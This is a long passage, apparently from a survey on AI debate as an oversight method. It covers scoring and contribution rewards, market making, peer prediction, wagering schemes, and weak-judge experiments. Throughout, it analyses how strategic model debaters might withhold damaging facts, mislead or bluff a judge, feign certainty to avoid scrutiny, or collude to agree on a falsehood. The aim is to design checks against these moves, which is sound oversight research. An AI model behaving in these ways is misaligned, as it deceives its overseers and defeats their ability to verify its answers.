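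A much better rule is possible when the debaters know each other's evidence. The politician highlights each possible set with a probability of about 0.45 per cent. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which one wins and publishes the result. On average, the stronger economist has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one has about 0.3, so the weaker one usually has none. If the weaker economist has one, the stronger economist knows which it is and can choose from the roughly 80 sets that beat it. The error is at most 0.0035 per cent, and as the ratio of *m* to *n* grows, it falls faster than one over any power of that ratio. The closest case in AI debate is two debaters who have read the same text.

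Extra evidence can even hinder a debater who doesn't know what evidence the rival holds. Heckett and Conitzer give a case that works like rock-paper-scissors, in which the debater who should win always holds only the item that beats the rival's. A simple rule then never errs. If the same debater holds all three items, it can no longer work out which one the rival has, and every rule errs at least a sixth of the time.

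An overseer can quickly calculate how often a given rule goes wrong. But deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even writing a rule down can be impractical. The politician recognises 200 historical periods, so the full table of outcomes would have about 65 million rows and as many columns.

The judge must also commit to the rule. The economists choose their cases to suit the ranking, but if they expected the politician to ignore the ranking and side with the more convincing cases, they would present convincing cases instead, and the ranking would no longer measure anything. In a debate with several turns, the judge cannot enforce rules that depend on how Bob would have replied to a different opening, because the judge sees only his actual reply.

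A developer could commit to the ranking by having software compute it. The software would need a fixed list of admissible evidence, though, because a language model could otherwise reword the same evidence until it ranked highly. A ranking also counts evidence without considering its strength, so the wrong side will usually win if it has many weak cases and the right side has a few strong ones.

### Paying for a better-informed judge

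To reward a debater for sharing a fact that hurts its own side, the overseer has to stop rewarding victory. The usual tool is a scoring rule, which assigns a score to a stated probability once the true answer is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster always expects a higher score from stating the probability it believes than from stating any other.

The base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the true answer is a strictly proper score. A forecaster who believes "yes" with 70 per cent probability expects a score of −0.88 from saying 70 per cent and −1.10 from saying 90 per cent. Using the probability itself as the score is not proper, because the same forecaster would expect 0.58 from saying 70 per cent and 0.70 from claiming to be certain.

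In a debate, the judge states a probability and the debaters try to move it. A contribution reward pays each debater the amount by which its statement changes the judge's score. A debater earns 0.68 for a statement that raises the probability of the true answer from 50 to 80 per cent, and loses 1.32 for one that lowers it from 50 to 20 per cent. The payments for a whole debate add up to the judge's final score minus the initial one, so the overseer never pays more than 1 in total for a yes-or-no question that starts at 50–50. Robin Hanson devised this scheme for prediction markets, where traders move a market price instead of a judge's probability.

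This rule changes the outcome of the earlier example, in which two debaters might each hold a proof. Suppose A is true, Bob is arguing for B, and only Bob has the proof of A. If he shows it, the judge's probability of A rises from 50 to 100 per cent and Bob earns 1. If he stays silent, the probability stays at 50 per cent and he earns nothing. So he shows it, and Alice would do the same with a proof of B. The judge now sees every proof that either debater has, so accuracy rises from 75 per cent to 87.5 per cent, which matches the pooled-knowledge benchmark.

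Rewarding information is harder than that example suggests, because most evidence, unlike a proof, doesn't show the overseer the true answer. If Bob's fact moves the judge from 50 to 70 per cent "yes", the overseer should add 0.49 to his reward if the answer is yes and subtract 0.74 if it is no, but it held the debate because it didn't know the answer. It can't reward him for the size of the movement alone, since a convincing lie would then earn as much as a convincing fact.

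One workaround is to give contribution rewards in training on questions with known answers and hope that the debaters behave the same way on other questions. Even then, a debater may learn slowly, as the critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did.

The rewards also depend on how well the judge responds to evidence. Suppose Bob has a fact that should move the judge to 70 per cent, but this judge would overreact and move to 99 per cent. Bob still believes 70 per cent, so he expects to lose about 1 by disclosing the fact and does better to keep quiet. A contribution reward makes Bob want the judge to share his belief. If a true statement would push the judge past that belief, the reward encourages Bob to withhold the statement or to mislead the judge in the other direction.

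### Speaking first or waiting

A debater's reward for a fact depends on what the judge has already heard. In the proof example, Bob's proof earns him 1 if he shows it first and nothing if Alice has already shown hers. Alice has a proof half the time, so if she speaks at the first opportunity, waiting cuts Bob's expected reward from 1 to 0.5. Both debaters therefore speak immediately. Their proofs are informational substitutes, meaning each is worth less to a judge who already has the other.

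Facts can also be complements, worth more together than apart. Suppose the question is whether two laboratories got the same result. Alice knows the first laboratory's result and Bob knows the second's, and each result was independently equally likely to be positive or negative. Whoever reveals a result first earns nothing, because the judge's probability stays at 50 per cent, while whoever reveals the other result settles the question and earns 1. Each debater would rather go second, so both may wait until the debate is nearly over.

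Yiling Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, studied traders paid according to changes in the log score. Honest reporting at the first opportunity is an equilibrium if the traders' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, as with the two proofs, but not if the signals are independent without fixing the answer, as with the laboratory results. Chen and Waggoner (2016), in *Informational Substitutes*, showed more generally that traders disclose immediately when their signals are substitutes and delay when they are complements.

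That is a problem for questions like the drug trial plan, because debaters have most reason to hold back the facts that most need pooling. The 2010 paper suggests shrinking the payments over time. This makes waiting less attractive, but whoever speaks first in the laboratory example still gets nothing.

An overseer with an AI judge could solve that problem by showing the facts to fresh copies of the judge in both orders and averaging the rewards. Alice's result earns 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so she and Bob would each get 0.5 no matter who disclosed first. Ten statements can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so in a longer debate the overseer would have to use a sample of the orders.

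### Paying when nobody knows the true answer

Several schemes replace the true answer with something else. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes one in which a model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then writes something intended to move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction.

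Suppose the first model predicts that an engineer will end up 70 per cent sure that a bridge design is safe. The adversary points out a flaw, and the engineer's confidence falls to 20 per cent. With training, the first model learns to predict 20 per cent from the start. The adversary can then gain only by moving the engineer away from 20 per cent, for example with a calculation showing that the flaw is harmless. If training goes well, the adversary eventually can't find any argument that shifts the prediction, and the overseer uses that prediction as the answer.

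The adversary has no side to defend, so it has no reason to hide a fact because it supports a particular answer. But its reward depends on what changes the engineer's opinion, which may not be the truth. If the engineer ignores every argument, the first model predicts the engineer's initial opinion, the adversary gets the same reward whatever it writes, and the procedure adds no information. If the engineer believes a falsehood that nobody can rebut, the adversary gets as much reward for it as for pointing out a real flaw. An obfuscated argument would have this effect.

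An adversary that planned several steps ahead might also mislead the engineer first, then profit from the correction. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which proposes market making for groups of language models, notes that the agents can be myopic, with no access to past information, and argues that this prevents long-term manipulation. It also describes market making as turning the search for truth into an equilibrium of incentives, but this holds only if what the person believes after hearing everything is true.

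The overseer can instead base the rewards on a later investigation. Investigating every question would defeat the purpose of the debate, so the overseer could pick one question in twenty at random, give an expert several weeks to study it, and multiply the rewards for that question by twenty. Each debater's expected reward is the same as if every question were investigated, but the training signal is much noisier.

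Debaters paid in this way have an incentive to predict the auditor's conclusion, even when it is mistaken. Suppose Bob's evidence makes him 90 per cent sure that the answer is yes, but he knows that the auditor won't understand the evidence and has a 70 per cent chance of concluding no. He then does best by persuading the judge that the probability of yes is 30 per cent. The problem is worse if the auditor reads the debate and tends to accept its conclusion, because Alice and Bob could then agree to convince the judge of either answer, wait for the auditor to confirm it, and share the payment. To prevent this, the auditor has to investigate without seeing the debate.

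Peer prediction checks one agent's report against another's instead of using an audit. The simplest version rewards two models when their answers match. If both have the correct answer, they can match by reporting it, but they can also earn the full reward by always saying yes, without looking at the question.

More careful versions treat each report as a forecast of what the other agent will report. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use this approach to get honest reports from AI agents whose preferences the designer doesn't know. In their example, the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two agents privately sees a high or a low signal. Both see high if the truth is 1, while one sees high and the other low if it is 0. The human wants both agents to take the action that matches the truth, but each agent prefers action 1 regardless.

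An agent that sees high believes that the other has seen high with a probability of two-thirds. An agent that sees low is sure of it. The designer knows this, so it can turn each report into the matching forecast and apply a proper scoring rule based on squared errors. If the other agent is honest, these are the expected scores:

| Signal the agent saw | If it reports high | If it reports low |
| --- | --- | --- |
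| High | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Low | 7/9 | 1 |

Honesty raises the score by 2/9 in either row. The rest of the reward cancels the agent's preference for action 1 and imposes an infinite penalty on any action other than the one the designer wants. When agents may have different preferences, the designer multiplies the scores until honesty outweighs any gain from lying. If lying could gain an agent up to 1, multiplying by 4.5 would be enough.

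This method works only if agents with different preferences or abilities also have different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer knows which beliefs go with which preferences and abilities. Knowing this about a language model is a demanding requirement. The designer must also be able to make rewards as large as necessary, which is easier with AI systems than with people because training rewards need not cost money.

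Even when all these conditions hold, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. With the scores in the example, Alice could always report low and Bob always report high, whatever they saw. Alice would then score 1 every time and Bob 1/9, and neither could score higher by changing strategy alone. Both would always take action 0, which is right only half the time. When both report honestly, each scores 2/3 on average, so Alice would prefer the uninformative arrangement, although it lowers their total score. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

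Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a separate expert model to estimate how likely one model's answer was, given another's. Training on pairs of answers ranked by the resulting peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when the researchers fine-tuned it to deceive. Peer scoring worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert.

### Letting models bet on what they know

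When the true answer does become known, models can also signal how much they know by betting. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a scheme called WALLA for groups of models in which some have private documents or specialist training. Each model reports a probability for every answer and places a wager *w*. Once the answer is known, it receives

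*w* × (its score − a baseline − *c* × *w*)

The score comes from a strictly proper rule, and *c* is a constant that penalizes large wagers. The baseline depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers. A model can't affect it by misreporting, so an honest prediction is best whatever the others do.

The best wager is proportional to how far a model expects to beat the baseline. If *c* is 0.5 and a model expects to beat the baseline by 0.2, it should wager 0.2, for an expected payment of 0.02. If it wagered 0.4, it would expect to break even. A model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing. The overseer then averages the predictions, weighted by wager, so models that expect to beat the baseline by more have more influence on the average.

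Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. The first is the average of the other models' scores, which can let a model with no information profit when the others disagree. Suppose two models wager equally and give "yes" probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent. Their average loss under squared error is 0.34 whichever answer is right, while a third model that has no information and gives 50 per cent loses only 0.25. If its wager is small enough, the third model makes a guaranteed profit. The second baseline is the score of the other models' average prediction. That average is also 50 per cent here, so the third model gains nothing. But under this baseline, a model can sometimes gain when another's prediction improves.

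Luo and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained a small network for each model to choose wagers from its internal state. The most relevant test gave a research abstract to one of four copies of a medical model and asked all four a question about it. A copy with the abstract was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and a copy without it 63.1 per cent. Weighting the four equally gave 71.7 per cent accuracy, while WALLA reached 87.0 per cent, nearly matching a copy with the abstract.

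The table compares WALLA, using the average-score baseline, with equal weights and with a central system that could read every model's internal state.

| Models and information | Equal weights | WALLA | Central system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four copies, one with the abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, one with the abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| The same, but another model has an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
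| Four different models, medical exam questions, no abstract | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general knowledge questions, no abstract | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

Differences in training improved accuracy much less than a private document did. WALLA beat the best single model by 1.4 percentage points on the medical exam questions and did slightly worse than it on the general knowledge questions. Overconfidence was part of the problem when the models differed. In the second row of the table, correcting each model's probabilities against known answers beforehand raised WALLA's accuracy from 82.1 to 86.2 per cent.

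Another test shows why wagers can be better than stated confidence. Luo and colleagues built forecasting problems in which private evidence often made the correct forecast less certain. Giving confident models more weight did worse than weighting all models equally, because it favoured models that hadn't seen the evidence. Under WALLA, the informed model always placed the largest wager. The combined forecast still got worse as the group grew from four models to twelve, probably because the small wagers of eleven uninformed models added up.

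These experiments tested whether models could learn to bet, but not whether the payments discouraged misreporting. The models' predictions came from fixed weights, and only the wagers responded to the payments, so no model could have learned to misreport. The models also reported only probabilities, without reasons or evidence, which leaves a judge nothing to check. After training, the wagers can weight predictions on new questions without an answer key, but if nobody learns the answers, a model loses nothing by betting heavily on questions it has no information about.

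## When a debate is worth running or entering

A debate can bring out everything the debaters know and still not be worth running, because the judge might have reached the same verdict without it. The overseer decides whether to hold a debate, but a debater that is free to refuse decides whether to enter based on what it expects to win, not on what the judge would learn. An overseer would gladly hold some debates that no well-informed debater would enter.

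### What a debate is worth to the overseer

Suppose a judge is right about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* before the debate, and the side that argues better is right with probability *r*. If the two err independently and *p* is higher than *r*, a judge who weighs both properly will keep the first opinion however the debate goes. If *r* is higher, the judge should follow the debate, and accuracy rises by *r* − *p*. When a mistake costs $1,000 and a debate costs $50, the debate is worth holding only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If the side that argues better is right 90 per cent of the time, the overseer should hold a debate only when the judge is less than 85 per cent likely to be right without it.

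Young makes a similar comparison for the number of debaters. In the geometric model, if the debaters so far can together score *a*, one more debater with private information worth *η* adds √(*a*² + *η*²) − *a*, which is the earlier formula for Δ with the group in Alice's place. For small *η* this is about *η*²/(2*a*). If each extra debater costs *c*, the overseer should therefore stop adding them once

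*a* ≥ *η*² / (2*c*)

With *c* = 0.01 and *η* = 0.1, the overseer should stop when the score reaches 0.5. If each debater brings 0.1 of new information, a group that starts at 0.3 would need 16 more debaters to reach that score. The first adds 0.016 to the score and the last adds 0.010. Together they add 0.2 and cost 0.16, for a net gain of 0.04.

Small changes in the inputs can move the threshold a lot. If *c* were 0.005 instead, the threshold would be 1, the highest possible score, so the overseer would never have a reason to stop. Nobody can yet measure *η* for real systems, so the rule is more useful for showing how quickly returns fall than for choosing a number.

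Under the rule, the overseer also considers only one additional debater at a time. When two debaters' facts are complements, the second can add more than the first, contrary to Young's claim that each addition is worth no more than the last if the overseer always picks the most useful remaining debater. In the metal rod example, suppose one debater measured the rod in winter and another in summer, the current group scores 0.6, and the rest of the answer depends on how much the rod expanded. If the two measurers' directions are 20 degrees apart, as before, either one alone adds only 0.016, but the two together add 0.4. If the overseer subtracts 0.05 for each debater added, following the rule would lead it to add neither and miss a net gain of 0.3.

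### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the closest thing to a test that an overseer could run before deciding whether to use debate. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model saw the task, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither version required a model to argue against its own judgment, so consultancy was a stronger baseline here than in experiments that made the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time.

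The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
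| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, although the data can't rule out gains of a few points in those two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims without testing them. Because each pairing met both conditions or neither, these five pairings can't show whether either condition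 would be enough alone.

Whether the critic helped depended on how it compared with the judge. The model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that advantage alone doesn't ensure a critic will help.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describes a success and a failure from these experiments. In the success, the task was to build a tree from *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge was told the true minimum and given a failing case. The judge then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5,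 and rejected the program.

In the failure, the proposer's program worked for every *n* from 1 upwards but wrongly printed 4 when *n* was 0. The critic pointed this out, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection after writing in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0. The program had no such rule. The critic had disclosed the right fact, and the judge could have confirmed it by reading a few lines of code.

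Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. This kind of error matters most to a developer who uses the verdicts as rewards, because it trains the model to repeat bad work.

### What else the same money could buy

An overseer doesn't have to run a whole debate, since a single critique takes fewer resources and gave nearly all the benefit in the three successful pairings. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who saw the full exchange, and the two gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. These models weren't trained to debate, though, and rebuttals might matter more when a critic has learned to bluff. In the training experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, letting Alice reply restored most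 of her lost accuracy.

A stronger judge is another option. For the first pairing, the researchers kept the transcripts and replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the judge sees | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer alone | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| The answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 |
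| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

With a stronger judge, the gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because that judge needed the critic less. But the weaker judge with one critique did better than the stronger judge with the answer alone. A simpler prompt for the weaker judge raised its consultancy score to 77.4 and cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points, so about half the original gain came from instructions that had made consultancy look worse. Adding a second consultant who never saw the first one's work didn't close the gap with debate.

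In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. An overseer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly, without a judge. A judge becomes necessary when the critic could gain by misleading people, and these critics had no such reward. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker judge can learn what a candid critic knows, which is easier than getting that information from a critic trained to win.

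Elasky and colleagues recommend that the overseer run an audit before using debate on a new kind of question. The overseer takes a small set of questions with known answers, measures whether the critic classifies them better than the judge, and reads some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible advice for code, but it is harder to follow for research plans or long pieces of writing, where known answers are scarce.

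### Debating only the doubtful cases

The calculation with *p* and *r* suggests holding debates only when the judge is unsure, and some results support this. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), language models classified how the parts of an argument relate to each other. When the models debated every case, they corrected 249 errors and introduced 236. Most of the benefit came from cases where the first model had been unsure, while in cases where it had been confident, debate changed 49 classifications, 62 per cent of them for the worse. The researchers then limited debate to the least certain 14 per cent of cases, which saved most of the computation and avoided most of the new errors.

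*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gain from such a policy. A lead model answers first and consults others, one at a time, only if it gave a low probability to some part of its answer or was undecided between alternatives. Suppose it is unsure about a share *u* of questions, a consulted model has a useful clue on a share *ρ* of those, and seeing the clue raises accuracy by *δ*. Overall accuracy then rises by at least *u* × *ρ* × *δ*. With *u* = 0.2, *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.3, the gain is at least 3 percentage points, and the lead model consults others on only a fifth of questions.

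This result assumes that consulting a model with no useful lead does no harm on average. The discussions in *The Cost of Consensus*, where models gave up correct answers, suggest that this assumption can fail. Yoa and colleagues also designed their method for cooperating models with no judge. Its weakness for oversight is that the confidence of the model under scrutiny determines whether a debate happens. Confident mistakes never reach debate, and a model that lost reward in debates could learn to sound certain. An overseer can avoid this by using the judge's uncertainty instead of the debater's to decide when to hold a debate, and by sending a few randomly chosen confident cases to debate.

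### How much the judge has to read

Human time is often the most expensive part of a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if debate can settle a question in a reasonable time, it can do so with a judge who reads very little. In their proof, Alice writes out every step the judge would take in assessing the debate, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

If the answer depends on all *n* bits in the question, the judge has to read at least about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 for a million-bit question. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely reduces this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say the judge reads around 20 bits, but their method can need a few times more. For example, if assessing the original debate would take *n*³ steps, the judge reads about 63 bits. That is still tiny, but it doesn't account for the time the judge needs to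 understand those bits.

These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where Alice went wrong. Without that knowledge, debate needs far more human judgements. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* took about 190 to catch a false claim reliably in an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4. Each added level multiplies the number by the sensitivity, so with ten levels any protocol would need at least about 900,000. Much of a second debater's value to an overseer may therefore come from knowing where to look for errors.

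In training, a developer could keep to one human judgement per question by raising the penalty for getting caught. If a false answer has a 1 in 64 chance of exposure and earns a reward of 1 when it isn't exposed, its expected reward is negative once the penalty exceeds 63. But the model would rarely receive the penalty, so it might take a long time to learn from it.

### Why informed debaters would refuse

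Under the participation condition, two evenly matched debaters would both decline a debate if arguing left them any worse off. A debater with private reasons to expect a win should also consider why the other is willing to debate, since the other may have private reasons too.

Suppose each debater has a strength between 0 and 1 that only it knows, with every value equally likely. The stronger debater wins, and the debate takes place only if both agree. The payoffs are again 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for staying out, and arguing reduces each debater's payoff by 0.1. Against a random opponent, a debater with strength 0.6 wins 60 per cent of the time, which is more than the 55 per cent it needs to break even. But an opponent reasoning the same way will agree only if its strength is at least 0.55, and the first debater beats such opponents only one time in nine. To win 55 per cent of the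 time against them, it would need a strength of about 0.80. If both debaters use 0.80 as their cut-off, the same reasoning raises it to 0.91, then 0.96, and so on until nobody enters.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that if risk-averse traders start from an allocation that no trade could improve for everyone, private information that arrives later can't lead them to trade with each other. This is because an offer to trade reveals that the other side expects to gain. According to *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, Kreps (1977) and Tirole (1982) proved similar results for risk-neutral traders, who are closer to an AI system that maximises expected reward.

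Two debaters with a common prior won't both agree to enter a zero-sum debate if arguing takes effort. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Suppose there were cases in which both agreed to enter. Each debater would be willing in every such case, so each must expect an average payoff of at least zero across them. But one debater's win is the other's loss, and arguing takes effort, so their average payoffs add up to less than zero and can't both be at least zero. Without a common prior, both may enter, as two overconfident debaters would if each thought they won 60 per cent of their debates.

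An overseer who wants debates between well-informed volunteers must therefore penalise refusal or pay for entry. If refusing counted as a loss, a debater with even a 5 per cent chance of winning would prefer to argue. If the overseer pays for entry instead, covering the 0.1 cost of arguing isn't enough to attract anyone in the example with strengths, because the weakest debater willing to enter loses to everyone else who enters. The overseer would have to pay each debater 1.1 to make up for a certain loss as well, which leaves the winner with 2 and the loser with 0. A smaller payment would be enough if the outcome depended partly on luck. In the wagering scheme of Luo and colleagues, a model can guarantee itself zero by wagering nothing, and the overseer accepts a limited loss in return.

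### Models that cannot refuse but can agree

A model in training can't refuse to debate, and arguing lowers its reward only if the developer deducts something for length or computation. A fixed reward for taking part wouldn't change what the model learns, because training favours outputs that score higher than the alternatives, and a fixed reward raises every score equally. The no-trade argument therefore doesn't rule out debates in training.

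Whether a debate is worth entering matters more when models can get out of it by conceding, agreeing with the other side or choosing which answer to defend. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, conceding scores −0.5 and arguing deducts 0.1. A debater should then concede when its chance of winning is below 30 per cent. This saves the judge from hearing hopeless cases, but whether a case is hopeless depends on the expected verdict, so a debater with the right answer would also concede if the judge was almost certain to reject it. If conceding scores the same as losing and there is no deduction for arguing, no debater concedes while it has any chance of winning. This fits what happened when Bob stopped admitting that correct solutions were correct.

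Another risk is that debaters will agree whichever answer is true. If each gets 0 for agreeing and arguing itself reduces their reward, the no-trade argument applies to the decision to disagree, so well-informed debaters would agree every time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this by letting both sides win or both lose, so the critic can win by agreeing with a correct answer. A developer who trained models this way would need some independent check on the verdict, because both sides could be wrong together.

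### Debates that start only when answers differ

An overseer can save money by asking several models for an answer and holding a debate only if they disagree. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses what strategic models would do under this rule. In the paper's setup, every model knows the true answer but the human does not. The models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human must accept their answer. Otherwise, each model presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the human then picks one. The models that gave the chosen answer share a prize of 1. Each model also cares slightly about whether the human ends up right, and may prefer the human to be wrong.

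The human takes evidence at face value. Each piece makes an answer look more likely by a fixed amount, adjusted slightly up or down if the answer is true. In a long enough debate, the answer that more models support wins, and if support is equal, the answer that is easier to argue for wins.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, answer in turn, and the truth is slightly easier to argue for. If Alice gives the true answer, Bob would lose a debate by contradicting her, so he agrees and they share the prize. If she gives the false answer, Bob can contradict her and win the whole prize. Alice foresees this and tells the truth, even if both would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. They answer truthfully because a debate is possible, although none takes place. If the false answer is easier to argue for, the same reasoning leads both to give it, even if both would slightly prefer the human to be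 right.

With three models there are no ties, so it no longer matters which answer is easier to argue for. If the first two disagree, the third decides the majority and gets half the prize either way, so it picks the outcome it prefers. If the models prefer the human to be wrong, the first two can foresee that the false answer will win, and all three give it. Sornwanee proves that this pattern extends to any even or odd number of models when the models prefer one outcome but the opposite answer is easier to argue for. The analysis allows only two possible answers.

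Adding a third debater can therefore change the outcome from every debater stating the truth to every debater stating a falsehood. The exact dependence on whether the number of debaters is odd or even comes from assuming that the bigger side always wins, a rule that a judge who read the arguments carefully would not follow. But the two-model case suggests more generally that agreement between strategic models is good evidence only if the truth would have won the debate they avoided. Trusting their agreement therefore relies on the same assumption that Irving and colleagues made, that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

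The threat must also be credible. Suppose the human starts out 90 per cent sure of the false answer, and each round gives the truth an advantage of 0.1 on Sornwanee's logarithmic scale. The truth overtakes the false answer only after 22 rounds. If the models expect the human to stop after ten, they will expect the false answer to win, so both would give it from the start.

Real models can also agree because they share a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that shared mistakes are common, even among models from different companies. A rule that skips debate when answers match would miss all of them. The overseer could also run debates on a random sample of the unanimous answers, with one model assigned to argue against each answer.

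### When evidence takes effort to find

If debaters must search for evidence instead of already having it, the reward must also make searching worthwhile. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) use this requirement to explain why organisations and courts might rely on two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. They assume that nobody can observe how hard an investigator searches, and that pay can depend only on the final decision. If a neutral investigator finds evidence for one side and then equally good evidence for the other, the decision is the same as if the search had found nothing. The investigator therefore has little reason to look at both sides.

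Suppose that a search on either side finds evidence 40 per cent of the time, and the decision departs from the status quo only if evidence turns up for just one side. A neutral investigator who gets a bonus if the decision changes will earn it 40 per cent of the time by searching one side and 48 per cent of the time by searching both, so the second search adds only 8 percentage points. Now suppose that two advocates, one for each side, each get a bonus if the decision goes their way. If the other advocate is also searching, an advocate has a 24 per cent chance of the bonus with a search and no chance without one. Each advocate's bonus can therefore be a third the size of the investigator's and still make the search worthwhile. On average, the two advocates' bonuses add up to the cost of the two searches, while the investigator's bonus comes to three times that cost.

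This advantage depends on tying rewards to the decision. If the overseer can instead reward what the judge learns, as with a contribution reward, a neutral investigator gets credit for both discoveries.

In the earlier example with two debaters, Alice finds a proof of the true answer with probability *q_A* and Bob with probability *q_B*. The judge guesses when nobody shows a proof, so Alice wins with probability ½ + (*q_A* − *q_B*)/4. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and searching hard enough to find a proof with probability *q* reduces a debater's payoff by *q*²/4. Alice's best choice is then *q_A* = 0.5 whatever Bob does, and Bob's is *q_B* = 0.5 whatever Alice does. Each wins half the time and loses 0.0625 to searching, for an expected payoff of 0.4375. A debater should enter only if the payoff from staying out is lower than that.

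The overseer gets 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent if nobody searched. The debaters would prefer that neither of them searched, because each would still win half the time and would save 0.0625. If they could agree to split the prize equally, they would, and the judge would learn nothing. Half of the proofs they find are also wasted, because those proofs favour the other side.

A larger prize makes debaters more willing to enter and makes them search harder. With a prize of 1.5, each chooses *q* = 0.75 and expects a payoff of about 0.61, and the judge is right 87.5 per cent of the time. With a prize of 2, each searches hard enough to be certain of finding the proof and expects a payoff of 0.75, and the judge is always right.

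The debater who finds searching harder is the first to leave. Suppose the prize is 1 again, but Bob's search costs five times as much as Alice's. He chooses *q_B* = 0.1 and expects a payoff of 0.39, while Alice expects 0.54. If staying out pays 0.4, Bob declines to enter and Alice is left as a consultant. If the judge still guesses when no proof appears, accuracy falls from 65 to 62.5 per cent. Paying Bob just over 0.01 would keep him in the debate, and the overseer should do so if 2.5 percentage points of accuracy are worth more than that.
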